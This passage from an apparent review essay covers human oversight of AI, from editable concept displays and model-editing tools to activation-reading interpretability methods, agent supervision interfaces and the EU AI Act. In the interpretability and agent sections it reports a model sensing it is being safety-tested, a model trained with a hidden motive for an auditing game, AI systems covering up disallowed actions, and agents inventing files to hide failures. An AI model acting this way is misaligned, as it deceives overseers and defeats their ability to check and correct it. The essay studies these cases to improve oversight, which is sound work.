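Neither form of concept display did significantly better overall than the answer alone. But seeing the concepts, even without being able to change them, was enough to reduce overreliance on the AI. When the AI was wrong about an email, people with this view-only display were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

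About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. The group as a whole mostly used the controls as intended, but in the sparrow task they changed only 33% of the wrong concepts, along with 5% of the right ones. Among people who made at least one change, accuracy on the sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than with the answer alone.

The people who used the controls may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to fully explain the result, because leaving out the same kind of people made no difference in the email task. But care might matter more with unfamiliar birds than with emails, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. The researchers advise using editable concepts when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to see. For example, anyone can check whether a bird's chest has stripes, but whether an email contains "time pressure"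 is partly a matter of opinion.

### Editing the model

Correcting a concept fixes one prediction. To prevent the same mistake in the future, somebody has to change the model itself.

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a tool that lets people without technical training correct a model. In explanatory debugging, the software explains its prediction and the user corrects the explanation. EluciDebug sorts messages by topic according to the words in them, and shows each important word with a bar for each topic. Raising a word's "hockey" bar has the same effect as if the word had appeared more often in the hockey messages the software learned from. Users can also add or remove words.

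In one experiment, 77 people had half an hour to improve a classifier that had learned from only ten messages about hockey and baseball. One group could only label more messages. The other could also edit the words the classifier used, and on average they added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted bars 18.3 times. Their classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the labelling group, even though they labelled an average of 47 messages and the labelling group averaged 182.

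The result reversed when the researchers retrained the classifiers to use every word in the labelled messages. The labelling group then scored 0.94 and the editing group 0.87. The editing controls seem to have distracted people from labelling, which would have helped more. Three people in the editing group labelled no messages.

Participants who could edit words also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. But during the test they had a chart of important words like the one in the tool, and the labelling group did not, so part of the gain may come from the chart.

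GAM Changer, a tool presented in *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), displays the curves of an additive model and lets users drag, flatten or smooth them. Physicians on the research team used it to edit a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, probably because hospitals had treated them sooner and more intensively. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to admit might send patients with asthma home, so the team removed the effect of asthma. The predicted risk also dropped sharply after age 100, and the team raised it to match that of slightly younger patients.

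Both tools warn users about the consequences of an edit:

- EluciDebug has unlimited undo, marks rising and falling confidence with arrows, and shades messages whose predicted topic has just changed. It also shows how many messages contain a word before the user adds it.
- GAM Changer recalculates accuracy after each edit for all patients, for the patients affected, and for a chosen group such as women. It keeps a history with notes on the reasons for each edit, and users have to review and confirm every edit before saving.

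GAM Changer showed that the edit for patients over 100 lowered overall accuracy by 0.04 percentage points and wrongly moved two of the 28 affected patients into the high-risk group. It also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. The physicians accepted the loss of accuracy because they considered a missed case worse than a false alarm.

### When an edit makes the model worse

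An accuracy score cannot always show whether an edit was a mistake. In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma did die less often, so removing the effect of asthma could make the model look less accurate on those records. But the hospital needs to know how likely these patients would be to die without prompt treatment, and the records contain little information about that. The physicians' edit is probably an improvement, but Wang and colleagues say further experiments are needed to find the right level of risk. The scores GAM Changer displayed were also weak evidence because the team calculated them on the model's training data.

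Experts disagree about edits too. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model that gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, perhaps because these applicants had little borrowing experience, but two of the five removed it anyway. One of the two did not want to punish people for having no debt, a judgment about fairness that measuring accuracy cannot settle. The other worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." All seven gave the tool the top rating for enjoyment, but that rating does not measure whether their edits were good.

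A correct edit can also cause mistakes, because other people are used to the old model. In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) found that an update could make an AI more accurate but its users less accurate, if the new version failed on cases where they had learned to trust the old one. A doctor who flattens a curve should tell colleagues which patients' predictions will change.

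### Contesting a decision

The person affected by a decision usually can't use any of these controls. Two of the data scientists in Wang and colleagues' study worked under rules that require lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, and they removed odd patterns from their models partly to make those reasons easier to explain. This may give applicants clearer reasons, but applicants also need a way to object.

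An applicant who is refused a loan might say that the file includes a debt they have already repaid. A reviewer can check the debt, correct the file and run the model again, much as they would correct a concept. The applicant might instead accept the facts but object that the model penalises people who have never borrowed. Making an exception for one applicant would be unfair to everyone else in the same position, so the lender would have to edit the model and review earlier refusals.

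In both cases the reviewer needs the version of the model that made the decision. If the lender has since updated the model, rerunning the case might produce a different answer without showing what went wrong the first time.

### What these tools need behind the interface

*X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general plan for software that has to meet such demands. The plan has five parts: the interface, the services that produce explanations, the models, the stored data, and a layer that directs requests, controls access and keeps logs. Each action a user can take in the interface depends on the system behind it.

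| What the user wants to do | What the software needs |
| --- | --- |
| Change a value and see the new prediction | Fast recalculation, or a good approximation |
| Compare two versions of a model | Saved copies of each model and its data |
| Go back to earlier work | A log of past actions, with limits on who can see it |

Speed matters because people lose their train of thought if they wait more than about a second, and some explanations take far longer to compute. Labarta and colleagues' system, SemanticLens, does the slow computation in advance. For a contested loan decision, the saved versions and logs would matter more than speed, because they let a reviewer reconstruct what the model predicted and why.

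SemanticLens also lets users turn parts of a neural network up or down. In one example, a model misclassified an image of a melanoma after somebody added the word "regular" to it. The user found a component that responded to text in images and set its slider to −1, which switches the component off because the software multiplies its activity by 1 plus the slider's value. The prediction then changed back to melanoma.

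One image cannot show what switching off that component would do to other patients' predictions. A user would need before-and-after figures like those in GAM Changer before making such a change permanent. Labarta and colleagues have tried their plan only on this system, and have not measured its speed under heavy use or tested whether it helps users understand a model.

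## Tools for inspecting language models and supervising agents

Most of the tools described so far explain a single prediction, such as a 70% probability of cancer, but a language model writes whole paragraphs. Suppose the doctor with the lung scan pastes the patient's record into a chatbot and asks whether to do a biopsy. The chatbot recommends one and gives reasons. Its reply reads like an explanation, so the doctor may see no need for another. A feature attribution would also be awkward to use, because each word of the reply is a separate prediction with its own set of scores.

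AI agents are even harder to check. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, to carry out a task in many steps. If the doctor asks an agent to arrange the patient's follow-up, it might open the record, compare the scans, look up the guidelines, write a referral letter and book the biopsy. If it compared another patient's scans by mistake, the letter could still be well written and consistent with the guidelines. The doctor would find the mistake only by checking which scans the agent compared.

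### What current tools show

As a language model processes text, each layer represents each word (or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. All the tools in this table start from activations, except for reading the model's written reasoning, which anyone can do.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Where another model's interpretation enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
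| Written reasoning | The user's request | Text that the model writes before its answer | Nowhere, unless a second model summarises the text |
| Labelled internal features | Activations | A list of active features with short labels | A language model often writes the labels |
| Attribution graph | Activations for one prompt | A diagram of how internal features influenced each other and the output | The labels again |
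| Text translation | One activation | A few paragraphs of prose | A trained model writes all of it |

A model's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to obtain, and interfaces such as ReTrace make it easier to check. But it may leave out what determined the answer. It is also becoming less complete. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

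To find internal features, researchers train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is an internal feature, as opposed to an input feature such as the size of the shadow. The patterns have no names at first, so a person or a language model reads the passages in which a pattern is most active and writes a label for it.

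That label can easily be too narrow. If the passages that activate the pattern most strongly are all about tumours, the label will probably be "cancer", even if the pattern is also weakly active for any kind of bad news. A doctor who saw "cancer" appear as the model processed a patient's record might conclude that the model had detected signs of a tumour, when the record only mentioned a bereavement.

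An attribution graph traces how internal features led to one particular output. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active before the model began the second line, which a reader could not tell from the couplet alone. However, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs both produce complex outputs that trained researchers need to interpret carefully.

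Text translations are meant to remove that difficulty. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of a language model. One is the model under study. The second, the verbaliser, receives an activation from it and writes a description. The third, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The researchers train the verbaliser and the reconstructor together and reward descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions:

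score = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A description that carries no information scores 0, and one that allows a perfect reconstruction scores 1. After training, the scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained it on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote of the original text. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. However, the other model's selection of what mattered in a text shaped the translations from the start, and they kept the style of its summaries throughout training.

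### Whether the descriptions are faithful

This training does not reward the verbaliser for writing true sentences, so a false sentence can score well if it helps the reconstructor. For example, when a text mentions a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might wrongly write that it names a particular king. That detail presumably still points the reconstructor towards the right dynasty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translations are often wrong about details but usually right about the general theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read translations for themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods. A reader can catch an invented king by checking the original text, but has no text to check when a translation claims that the model was planning to deceive somebody. Reading for themes also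 makes it easier for people to find what they expect, as when one data scientist found a reason to accept the false spike in income at age 38.

One way to test a translation is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet, this time using Claude Opus 4.6. In the translation at the end of the first line, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse."

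The edit worked about half the time, and some of the successful lines were odd. The successes are good evidence that the translation captured something that influenced the rhyme. The failures are harder to interpret, because the translation may have been incomplete, or the plan may have been spread over several words or layers while the researchers changed only one.

The researchers also examined whether models recognise safety tests. In one test, Claude could have blackmailed an engineer and didn't. It wrote nothing about being tested, but a translation included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Translations contained signs of such suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These signs became rarer when the researchers made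 the tests more realistic.

One would expect this pattern if the translations were faithful, but it could also arise if the verbaliser recognised the tests itself. An activation carries information about the text the model is reading, and the verbaliser could use that information to identify and describe a test even if the model under study made no use of it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines whether such methods add anything about the model's inner workings. A useful control is to have a language model describe the same text without activations. If its descriptions are just as informative, the activations have added nothing.

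In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to make the interpretation of activations easier to inspect by splitting it into two steps. Their software first reconstructs the source text from the activation. A separate, unchanged model then answers questions using only that reconstruction. A person can read the reconstruction to see whether a wrong answer came from errors in the recovered text or from the second model misinterpreting it. However, it is easier to verify a reconstruction of the original model's input than one of its conclusions.

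Faithfulness can also mean something more practical. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging an explanation by whether it makes an observer better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose a language model recommends a biopsy "because the shadow has grown". The observer predicts what it would recommend if the shadow had stayed the same size, once with the explanation and once without:

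value of the explanation = accuracy of predictions with it − accuracy without it

If the model would recommend a biopsy either way, the explanation will mislead the observer. The paper reports that models' explanations of their own answers do help with such predictions. This is encouraging for written reasons, which gave earlier researchers so much trouble, but explanations that help on average can still be badly wrong in individual cases. An explanation could also improve predictions without describing the process inside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can disagree depending on the task and model, so passing one test does not establish that an explanation is faithful.

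### Where developers use these tools

Despite these problems, translations can help generate hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the translations repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that had been put into English but paired with replies left in their original language. The researchers could verify this finding directly, so it did not matter much whether every sentence of the translations was right.

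Anthropic also tested translations in an auditing game. It trained a model to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and had AI agents look for the cause. Without access to the training data that had caused the habits, the agents found the motivation in 12–15% of attempts with translations and in less than 3% with other tools. The game had no human auditors, so it shows little about how well people would judge the same translations.

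In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to focus on a full account of how models work, now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Examples include catching misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal and finding the causes of incidents. Lindsey considers this work urgent mainly because newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down, and because AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions their developers had disallowed.

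Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This seems about right given the experiments above. A flag gives an investigator a reason to look further into a conversation, but it would be much riskier to treat the absence of a flag as proof that nothing was wrong.

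### Showing internal signals to chatbot designers

Those tools are for specialists, but in *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tried showing internal signals to ordinary users. They asked 80 people in the US to design a chatbot for emotional support by writing its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour. Participants first predicted how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy. Then 42 of them saw a circular chart of trait scores calculated from the model's activations, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot and could revise the prompt.

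To calculate the scores, the researchers had a language model write pairs of opposite prompts, such as one asking for compassion and one asking for detachment. They recorded the chatbot model's activations as it answered questions under each prompt and kept the replies that another language model judged to fit. Subtracting the average activation for detachment from the average for compassion gave a direction for empathy, *b*. The score for a new system prompt with activation *a* measures how far *a* points in that direction:

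score = (*a* · *b*) ÷ length of *b*

For example, if the direction and the activation each had two numbers instead of thousands, a direction of (3, 4) and an activation of (2, 1) would give a score of (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits.

Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and serious. Still, on every trait, participants tended to predict higher values for chatbots that scored higher.

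Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but the experiment compared people's predictions with the software's scores, not with what the chatbots did in conversation. The scores also tracked the intended level of a trait more closely for some traits than others. When a language model wrote prompts to express a trait at five set levels, the level explained 73–90% of the variation in scores for five of the traits, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination. Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. Errors in the scores may therefore explain some of the apparent misjudgement.

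The chart made no measurable difference to what people did. Those who saw it wrote 1.64 versions of their prompt on average, compared with 1.58 for those who did not, and the final chatbots had similar trait scores. The chart also did not make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Those who saw it still rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and were keen to use it again.

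People who saw the chart also trusted their chatbot more afterwards than those who did not, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13. The paper attributes this to the chart, but the evidence is weak. The group that saw the chart had already reported slightly more trust beforehand, and the change in trust did not differ measurably between the groups. The difference in trust afterwards was also the only significant one among ten survey comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of at least one result that strong would be roughly one in three.

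Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy and short for the chart to matter, and that designers could add a step that forces people to think about the chart. One participant did notice from the chart that the chatbot was not prioritising honesty, even though the prompt had asked for it, and the chatbot then gave false information. An experiment in which participants had to avoid a specific fault would better test whether such warnings change what people build.

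### Models that teach people about themselves

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes "agentic interpretability", in which a model helps users understand it by explaining itself as a good teacher would. The model keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, offers explanations without being asked, and adjusts them over a long conversation. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, such as attribution graphs, in which researchers examine the internals of a model that plays no part in the explanation.

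In one hypothetical example, a chess model works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then sets puzzles that gradually introduce an idea no human has used. This builds on earlier work in which grandmasters learned concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. In another, called "open-model surgery", researchers switch off parts of a model while asking it to describe the effects, as surgeons talk to patients during brain operations. A model that gave a false account would have to keep it consistent with changes the researchers could see.

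The proposal depends on a cooperative model, and Kim and colleagues accept that inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. A conversation can leave out important behaviour, and a deceptive model could use it to mislead. Kim and colleagues argued in 2025 that it was a good time to learn from advanced models because most did not consistently show severe, overt deception. The attempted cover-ups that Lindsey mentions now weaken that argument.

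Even an honest model could mislead users, because whatever helps it find an explanation they will understand may also help it find one they will accept. Users could easily feel they understood the model when they had only found it agreeable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and undesired ways.

This is difficult to test because every conversation takes a different course and the user's replies are part of the method. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people where appropriate, but still want to know whether users do better at a real task, such as debugging a model. Asking users to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs would also be a good test, as long as the model did not choose the inputs. Kim and colleagues would have the model write a report at the end of the conversation that people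 can share and criticise, though the same model would decide what to leave out.

### Approval prompts, plans and summaries

People who supervise agents usually see something much simpler than an attribution graph: a request for permission to act, a plan, or a summary of what the agent has done. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) lists several interfaces for agents that operate a computer screen, including pop-up notifications, split screens where a person can watch and reject actions, and tools for planning with the agent. The paper studies agents on websites with deceptive designs, a setting where it notes that earlier work on these interfaces had not examined how well people can supervise agents.

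Approval prompts can wear out the person who has to answer them, even though they look like the safest option. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve many prompts in a row stop paying close attention. The earlier rule about when checking is worthwhile suggests why. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong. Checking an action is then worth at most 1% of the harm a mistake would do. That is 0.1 units of effort for a file search where a mistake does 10 units of harm, and 10 units of effort for a biopsy booking where it does 1,000. If both produce the same pop-up, the doctor will get used to clicking "approve" on searches and may do the same with the booking.

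A plan lets the doctor object before anything happens, but the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the experiment with planted errors in AI-written plans, described earlier, participants accepted fewer of the errors when they were asked what assumptions a step relied on. But they reviewed finished plans and drafts, and did not watch an agent at work or approve its actions under time pressure.

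Summaries save the most reading but also hide the most information. Agents have covered up failures by inventing files or substituting another source for one they could not open. A summary of the follow-up task might read "compared the patient's scans" even if the agent had opened another patient's. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking such summaries against the raw log of actions, which would show whose scans the agent had opened.

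### How supervising agents can weaken the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, arguing that supervising them erodes the abilities that supervision requires. Because users mostly watch and approve, they get less practice at gathering evidence and spotting anomalies, and they lose track of what the agent is doing.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signs of user approval. If a tired supervisor approves a confident, easily skimmed plan without reading it closely, training on that approval would make such plans more common, and the next supervisor would have even less reason to look closely.

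Research in many fields supports the claim that people lose skills and awareness when automation does their work. The evidence about agents is weaker because it is more recent and relies partly on developers' own accounts of finding the work dull. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, but that task is quite different from supervising an agent. They present the feedback loop as a risk and have not measured it.

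Their proposals for the interface would look something like this for the follow-up agent:

| Proposal | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Commit first | The doctor records whether a biopsy seems necessary before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Choose when to see the output | The doctor can work unaided and open the agent's output later, or not at all |
| Reasoning probe | Before the booking, the software asks what assumption the approval rests on |
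| Limits on autonomy | The agent may read and draft freely but needs permission to book |
| Batch review | The doctor sees the letter, the booking and any changes to the record together |
| Automatic checks | Software confirms that every scan belongs to this patient |

The automatic check would catch the mix-up without relying on the doctor's attention. Proposals that ask the doctor to think harder have a more mixed record, as the experiments on judging first showed. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested the set of proposals on people supervising agents.

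They also want organisations to measure how well supervision is working. If a reviewer spends less and less time on each request but approves as many as before, that could be a sign of trouble, though it could also mean that the reviewer has become more skilled. Planting known errors gives clearer evidence, because in normal use nobody knows which of an agent's actions were wrong, so overreliance can't be calculated. If a hospital planted 20 errors over a month and a doctor approved 12 of them, overreliance on those errors would be 60%. But real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, and a doctor whose performance review depended on the result might start looking for the planted errors.

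Other proposals concern the organisation more than the software, such as regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and making sure the person who approves an agent's work does not profit from approving it. Several of these have an advantage over a better interface because they still work when the supervisor's judgment is already failing.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a plan that is still unfolding. They partly agree that better explanations and logs would help. But people need attention and expertise to use an explanation, and an explanation can't restore the attention of someone who has been approving requests all day.

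## Teams, workplaces and legal duties

A hospital can organise its work so that patients don't depend on one tired doctor's approval. Colleagues can review the same case, staff can report failures, and managers can decide how much time a review gets. The law also affects what happens to a doctor who disagrees with the AI and turns out to be wrong.

### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations avoid catastrophes even though their work is dangerous, such as nuclear power plants, air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. In *Sensible AI*, their paper on Weick's seven properties, Kaur and colleagues take five principles from research on these "high-reliability organisations":

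- **Preoccupation with failure:** staff constantly look for failures, including very small ones.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** they treat each failure as unique, because a familiar label can stop people from looking at the details.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** they keep track of what their systems are doing and expect them to interact in unpredictable ways.
- **Commitment to resilience:** they train for emergencies and try to keep working when something fails.
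- **Deference to expertise:** they listen to the people closest to the problem, who are often junior.

For example, a radiographer at a hospital that uses the lung classifier might notice odd results on scans from a new machine. Under these principles, the hospital would investigate even if no patient had come to harm and no senior doctor had noticed anything.

Researchers drew the principles from organisations that had succeeded. Some organisations that failed may have followed them too, so it is hard to know how much each principle contributes to success.

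### Four design ideas

Kaur and colleagues turn the principles into four ideas for AI tools. Each has a technical form and a social one.

| Idea | In the software | In the team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seamful design (exposing the system's complications) | The doctor sees similar patients with different diagnoses | Staff learn how the system works and where it gets complicated |
| Prompting doubt | The tool highlights cases where the model is unsure, or asks whether a feature's score makes sense | Novices work with experts, and their questions make the experts look again |
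| Organised disagreement | Several people see the same output in different contexts | People with different roles each review the case before they discuss it |
| Continuous monitoring and feedback | Engineers keep testing the model and watch for changes in the data | Staff at any level can raise an alarm, and panels study the failures |

The paper proposes these ideas without testing them, but other experiments are relevant to some of them. The closest evidence on seamful design is discouraging. The interactive dashboards described earlier exposed more of the model but left data scientists tired and no more accurate. Showing one similar patient with a different diagnosis would require much less effort from the doctor.

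There is better evidence for prompting people to doubt the AI. Ghosh and colleagues found that questions about the assumptions in an AI-written plan led people to accept fewer of its errors. A general warning can also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who classified samples with advice from a biased AI took on less of its bias when they were warned. In one of the experiments, 93% of people who got the warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of people who got no warning. But a warning could also discourage people from following good advice.

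Organised disagreement could catch more errors, but it could also lead to more objections to correct answers. Suppose two doctors separately review the classifier's answers with the better tool from the first section, so each accepts 40% of the wrong answers and rejects 17.5% of the right ones. If their judgments are unrelated, both will accept only 16% of the wrong answers. For 100 patients, at least one doctor will object to about 17 of the 20 wrong answers, but also to about 26 of the 80 right ones. The doctors would then have about 42 cases to discuss, and the benefit would depend on how well they resolved them. In practice they would catch fewer errors, because doctors are likely to accept many of the same wrong answers.

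For monitoring, Kaur and colleagues suggest asking doctors to explain why they disregarded a prediction, so that the hospital can use those cases in later tests. These explanations could be valuable, but if doctors have to write them only when they disagree, agreeing becomes the easier choice. A hospital could avoid this by asking doctors to explain a random sample of all their decisions.

### Showing how colleagues used earlier advice

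In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Upol Ehsan and colleagues proposed "social transparency", in which a tool shows the AI's recommendation along with who acted on its earlier advice, what they did, when, and why. They explored the idea by interviewing 29 AI users and practitioners about an imagined tool. Such interviews can show what people would find useful, but not whether their decisions would improve.

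Social transparency could give the doctor information the model never had. For example, the doctor might read below the classifier's "cancer" label that a colleague rejected the same answer for this patient last year because the shadow was the same size on an older scan.

It could also spread conformity. Suppose a colleague has already judged the classifier's answer on the same scan, using the first tool from the earlier example. The doctor in that example accepted 87.5% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. An acceptance is therefore only 1.25 times as likely when the classifier is right as when it is wrong, so it raises the probability that the classifier is right from 80% to about 83%. A rejection is more informative and lowers that probability to about 63%.

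If ten colleagues accepted the answer independently, the probability would rise to about 97%. If nine of them had copied the first, the probability would stay at 83%, but the screen would look the same. A tally of colleagues who agreed could therefore mislead the doctor badly. Designers could reduce this risk by asking for the doctor's own view first, and by showing colleagues' reasons and the patients' eventual diagnoses instead of a count. Experiments would have to test whether this is enough.

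### Three months of overseeing a tutoring assistant

Experiments usually last about an hour, but overseeing an AI can be someone's job for months. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students could work through exercises with an AI assistant. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors read anonymised conversations, looked for bad behaviour by the assistant, and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week.

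The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether it made any difference. One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Their doubt was reasonable, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, and the researchers used it only once. In week nine, they revised the assistant's instructions to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing. They changed the tutors' interface at the same time.

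| Change | How the tutors responded |
| --- | --- |
| A filter for choosing conversations | Nearly all valued being able to concentrate on the interesting ones |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | They valued it, and one described "a sense of community" |
| Comments on their feedback | They valued these but wanted them sooner and more often |
| A button to save conversations for later | One used it to bring cases to colleagues and teaching assistants |
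| Messages to students | Some used these to point out specific mistakes, but students could not reply |
| The revised assistant | The purpose of the work became clearer, but they wanted continual changes |

In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. However, all but one rated the work as equally or less sociable than before, even though they were enthusiastic about the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made tutors notice how little contact the work still offered. With eight tutors and about three weeks of use, the ratings could also have changed for other reasons, such as end-of-term workload.

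The tutors also lacked a common standard. One realised that they had seen a problem in one chat and "the opposite" in another. An interface can help tutors find and discuss their disagreements, but Faas and colleagues argue that somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave and take responsibility for that decision. Without a standard, nobody can calculate how many of the assistant's errors the tutors missed. The study did not measure this, so although it shows which changes improved the tutors' experience of the work, it does not show which improved their performance.

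Those two aims may sometimes conflict. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's conversations, and designers could build on that to make the job more interesting. But Faas and colleagues warn that tutors who learn from the assistant may become less able to judge it independently.

### AI training and AI labels

Employers often respond to overreliance by training staff. But in the trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, described earlier, AI-trained physicians still scored lower with partly flawed advice than with accurate advice (73.3% compared with 84.9%). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians, all in Pakistan, had 75 minutes for six written cases. They could use ordinary references and were free to ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

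The averages understate the effect of the errors, because only three of the six recommendations in the flawed group contained them. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% on the cases with errors. Across all six cases, they put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group with accurate advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

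A label can also affect how people treat a recommendation. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The mark was always wrong, since the work deserved either 8 or 2. Teachers also saw a list of which of the five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark.

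The teachers then gave their own marks. These were their average distances from the fair mark:

| | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh (the work deserved 8) | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (the work deserved 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, while the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. The label made no measurable difference when the mark was too lenient. Under both labels, teachers ended up well away from the fair mark, so hiding the AI's involvement would remove only a small part of the problem.

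The reason for the difference is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute it mostly to teachers thinking the harsh AI was competent. But they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing their marks, so some may have been justifying their choices.

The effect was clearest among younger teachers and those who felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. In Lane and colleagues' experiment, evaluators of health innovations also followed negative advice especially often when it came with written reasons. A school that uses AI grading could therefore have a second teacher mark the lowest-scoring work without seeing the first mark.

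### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and education. Article 14 requires providers (the companies that develop the systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including with suitable interface tools (reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*). Under a later paragraph of the article, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

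According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), these duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for systems in a list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An AI that grades students would normally come under the earlier date, and one in a medical device under the later date. The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

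Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, and even a course on AI did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's study from the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that, by focusing on providers, the law does not adequately address two causes of the bias, design and context. The company behind the lung classifier can add a warning, but the hospital decides how long a doctor has for each scan. A separate article of the Act does require organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

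Enforcement is also difficult because an inspector can check that a warning exists or that staff attended a course, but can't easily check what a doctor is aware of during a busy shift. Testing doctors with planted errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose for people who supervise agents, would give better evidence.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, although there are exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Separate checks matter because they leave room for disagreement, whereas a second person who only countersigns the first decision adds little.

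### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

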